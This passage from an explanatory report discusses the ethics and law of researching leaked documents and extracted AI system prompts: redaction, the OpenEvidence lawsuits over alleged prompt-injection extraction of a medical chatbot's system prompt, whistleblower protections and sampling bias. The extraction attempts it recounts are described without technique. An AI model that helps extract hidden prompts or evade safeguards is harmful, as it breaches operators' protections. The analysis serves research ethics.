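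Few researchers report an ethics review. Thomas and colleagues examined 28 works that used or considered illicit data. Two had approval from an ethics board, both because they also involved surveys or similar research. Two had exemptions, and 24 did not mention a board. Only 12 had a section on ethics, and that share is probably higher than is typical, because Thomas and colleagues looked for papers that discussed ethics. The others could still have been ethical, but readers had no way to tell.

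### Protecting people named in the files

Internal files name staff who had no part in the leak, and may also name patients, customers and children. An engineer who wrote a careless message may be harassed over someone else's decision. European data-protection law covers these people and allows scientific research on their personal data, but calls for safeguards such as replacing names with codes. Fines for violations can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

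Archives protect personal information in different ways. Anyone can search UCSF's tobacco archive, and the library can black out sensitive personal details in it. Opioid files carry a greater risk because they can describe patients' health, so reviewers remove such details before publication. Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab put a searchable version of the redacted Facebook Papers online and asks readers to register. Distributed Denial of Secrets, a group that publishes leaks, gives the Gab data only to verified journalists and researchers.

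Restricting access to leaked material can fail. WikiLeaks first shared the unredacted US diplomatic cables only with selected journalists. Journalists later published a password that they believed was temporary, but it unlocked a copy of the archive that was already circulating, and the full cables became public. Redactions then no longer protected people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence.

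Redaction also removes evidence that readers need. If an archive blacks out someone's name and job title, a reader can't tell whether a warning came from a new recruit or a vice-president, so it is hard to judge what the company's leaders knew. Twelve redacted objections to a product could come from 12 people or from one. An archive could keep most of this information by giving each person a fixed code and a rough level of seniority, such as "Employee 14, middle manager". But a fixed code links everything that person wrote, and enough messages about projects and holidays may reveal who they are. The case for leaving names in is much stronger for senior executives, whose decisions are usually the point of the research.

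### Lawsuits over extracted prompts

Reading a prompt in a public collection carries less legal risk than extracting it. Ienca told ETH News, in *"We have to ask ourselves what to do with hacked data"*, that scientists may generally analyse published data if they had no part in the hack. Downloading such data might count as possessing stolen property in some countries, but Ienca knew of no scientist who had been charged for it.

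The best-known lawsuits over extraction involve competitors. OpenEvidence runs a chatbot that answers doctors' medical questions. In February 2025 it sued a rival, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's chief medical officer, Louis Mullie, in federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged that Mullie had registered with an invalid doctor's identification number and tried to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence counted the prompt among its "crown jewels".

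The complaint alleged theft of trade secrets, computer fraud, breach of the terms of use, circumventing protection of copyrighted material, and unfair competition. The first three claims matter most to people who study chatbots.

US law protects information as a trade secret if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by examining it, is a proper means. Gershenson and Pope (2026) ask in *Trade Secrets 2026* whether a prompt can qualify if any registered user can obtain it by asking. OpenEvidence's side compared prompts with software, whose source code can stay secret after the company sells the program. Its lawyer, Stephen Broome, said in *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* that the law's protection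 of computer code was "well-established". The comparison is imperfect because a buyer has to work to recover a program's source code, whereas a chatbot may state its prompt when asked.

In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Pathway Medical argued that it had never obtained a secret. The complaint described one 15-minute chat and left out the chatbot's replies, which Pathway said were variations on "This question is outside the scope of OpenEvidence". OpenEvidence had not given the court its prompt, even under seal. Pathway also pointed out that Anthropic publishes system prompts, and that an OpenEvidence engineer had registered on Pathway's service as a doctor.

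In OpenEvidence's case against Pathway, a court would have had to decide whether the text the chatbot produced was its real system prompt, a question that also troubles researchers. If the model had made up its reply, Pathway would have learned no secret. To prove a match, OpenEvidence would have had to show the judge the real prompt. The court would probably have sealed that prompt, so outsiders might have learned only that the two texts matched.

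The computer fraud claim rested on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans obtaining information from a computer without authorisation. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a system that are off-limits to them. Misusing information they were allowed to see is not enough. Pathway argued that the act doesn't cover public websites. OpenEvidence's best reply was that it gave unlimited access only to doctors, so using a false credential meant entering a part of the system that was off-limits. The claim would be weaker against a researcher who registers truthfully and asks questions any user could ask.

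Terms of service are a more likely problem for that researcher. Many companies forbid users to reverse engineer their products, and doing so can be a breach of contract even if it isn't a crime. The company might struggle to show that it lost money, but it can close the researcher's account without going to court.

None of OpenEvidence's cases resolved these questions. OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway in October 2025, after Doximity, which runs a professional network for doctors, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence dropped the suit without prejudice, leaving it free to sue again, and planned to pursue its allegations in a separate suit against Doximity. OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, soon afterwards, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI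 Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

In the Doximity case, OpenEvidence gave up its trade-secret claim and relied on claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. Doximity denied wrongdoing and countersued for defamation and false advertising. In January 2026, Judge Richard Stearns let both sides' claims go ahead without deciding whether any were true. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reported the end of the dispute on 20 October. The companies had asked the court to dismiss all claims permanently, according to a Taiwanese report, 何 (2026), *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*.

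OpenEvidence may have dropped the trade-secret claim because its lawyers thought it weak, or because they wanted to avoid identifying the secret. The case settled during discovery, when OpenEvidence faced a deadline to hand over important messages. Those messages might have shown how the company wrote and guarded its prompt, but they will now probably stay private.

### Whistleblowers and independent testers

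California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company.

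These rules would not cover most of the documents journalists have used so far. Meta's chatbot standards, for example, concerned romantic role-play with children, which is serious but not catastrophic as the act defines it. An older California law protects employees more broadly if they tell the government or a manager about something they reasonably believe violates the law. Neither law lists journalists among the people an employee may tell. Federal trade-secret law similarly gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime.

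The European Union's whistleblower directive goes further and can also protect people who go public, for instance if the authorities failed to act on their report or they had good reason to believe the public faced imminent danger. The EU AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act.

American law thus mainly protects disclosures that the public never sees. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish a yearly report on whistleblowers' disclosures, but only in anonymous and aggregated form. The report might show, for example, that staff at AI companies raised 30 concerns in a year, but it would not include the documents a historian would need to judge them.

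Independent testers have less protection than employees. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer fraud charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone testing whether a shop's AI assistant hides a competitor, which is not obviously a security flaw. In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered a request to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI models from the ban on circumventing technical locks. It declined, partly because that ban did not cause the obstacles researchers described, such as losing their accounts. Testers still depend on each company's permission, and a company can close the account of someone whose replay test it dislikes.

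### What the limits do to the findings

In their study of system prompts, Patsakis and colleagues set limits that an ethics board would probably welcome. They used only text that was already public and extracted nothing themselves. They reported totals for each company and avoided highlighting individual instructions that might help people extract prompts or evade safeguards.

Because the researchers extracted nothing, they depended on what volunteers had captured and couldn't make a fresh copy of a doubtful text, such as the Claude Sonnet 4.6 prompt that differed so much from the published one. A new capture might have shown whether the volunteers' copy was faulty, if Anthropic had not changed the prompt since.

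Totals are also hard to check. The researchers counted 639 emphatic rules about tools and 56 about safety or harmful content, a ratio of 11.4 to 1. If their program had mistaken 60 rules about harmful content for rules about tools, the true figures would be 579 and 116, a ratio of 5 to 1. A reader would need the individual lines to find such a mistake. The researchers identified the exact version of each collection they used, so anyone can download the same files and repeat the count while they remain online. A company could get them taken down with a successful copyright complaint.

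Legal pressure can bias a sample even if nobody sues. Suppose there are 100 chatbots, and half belong to companies that close the accounts of people who extract prompts. Volunteers capture prompts from 20% of these and from 80% of the others. If 60% of the strict companies' prompts contain an instruction against users' interests and only 30% of the others do, the numbers are:

| Companies | Chatbots | With such an instruction | Captured | Captured with such an instruction |
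|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| Lenient | 50 | 15 | 40 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 45 | 50 | 18 |

The true share is 45%, but the volunteers' collection would show 36%. If the two rates were swapped, so that the strict companies behaved better, the collection would show 54%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows whether the real bias makes the share look too high or too low. Recording which companies threaten or block testers would at least let researchers compare the two groups.

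Privacy rules remove a different part of the record. Complaints from patients, parents and users are often the best evidence that a product hurt someone, but they also contain the most personal information, while marketing plans contain very little. A carefully redacted archive will therefore tend to preserve evidence of what a company intended better than evidence of what happened to its customers.

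Controlled sharing can reduce these drawbacks. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, for example, lets other researchers use its sensitive data under a legal agreement, and an archive could use similar agreements to let a second team check quotations against the unredacted pages. Thomas and colleagues found that only four of the works they reviewed discussed any arrangement of this kind. Someone has to draft the agreements and vet each request, and a volunteer who runs a collection on GitHub is unlikely to have the time or legal help to do this.
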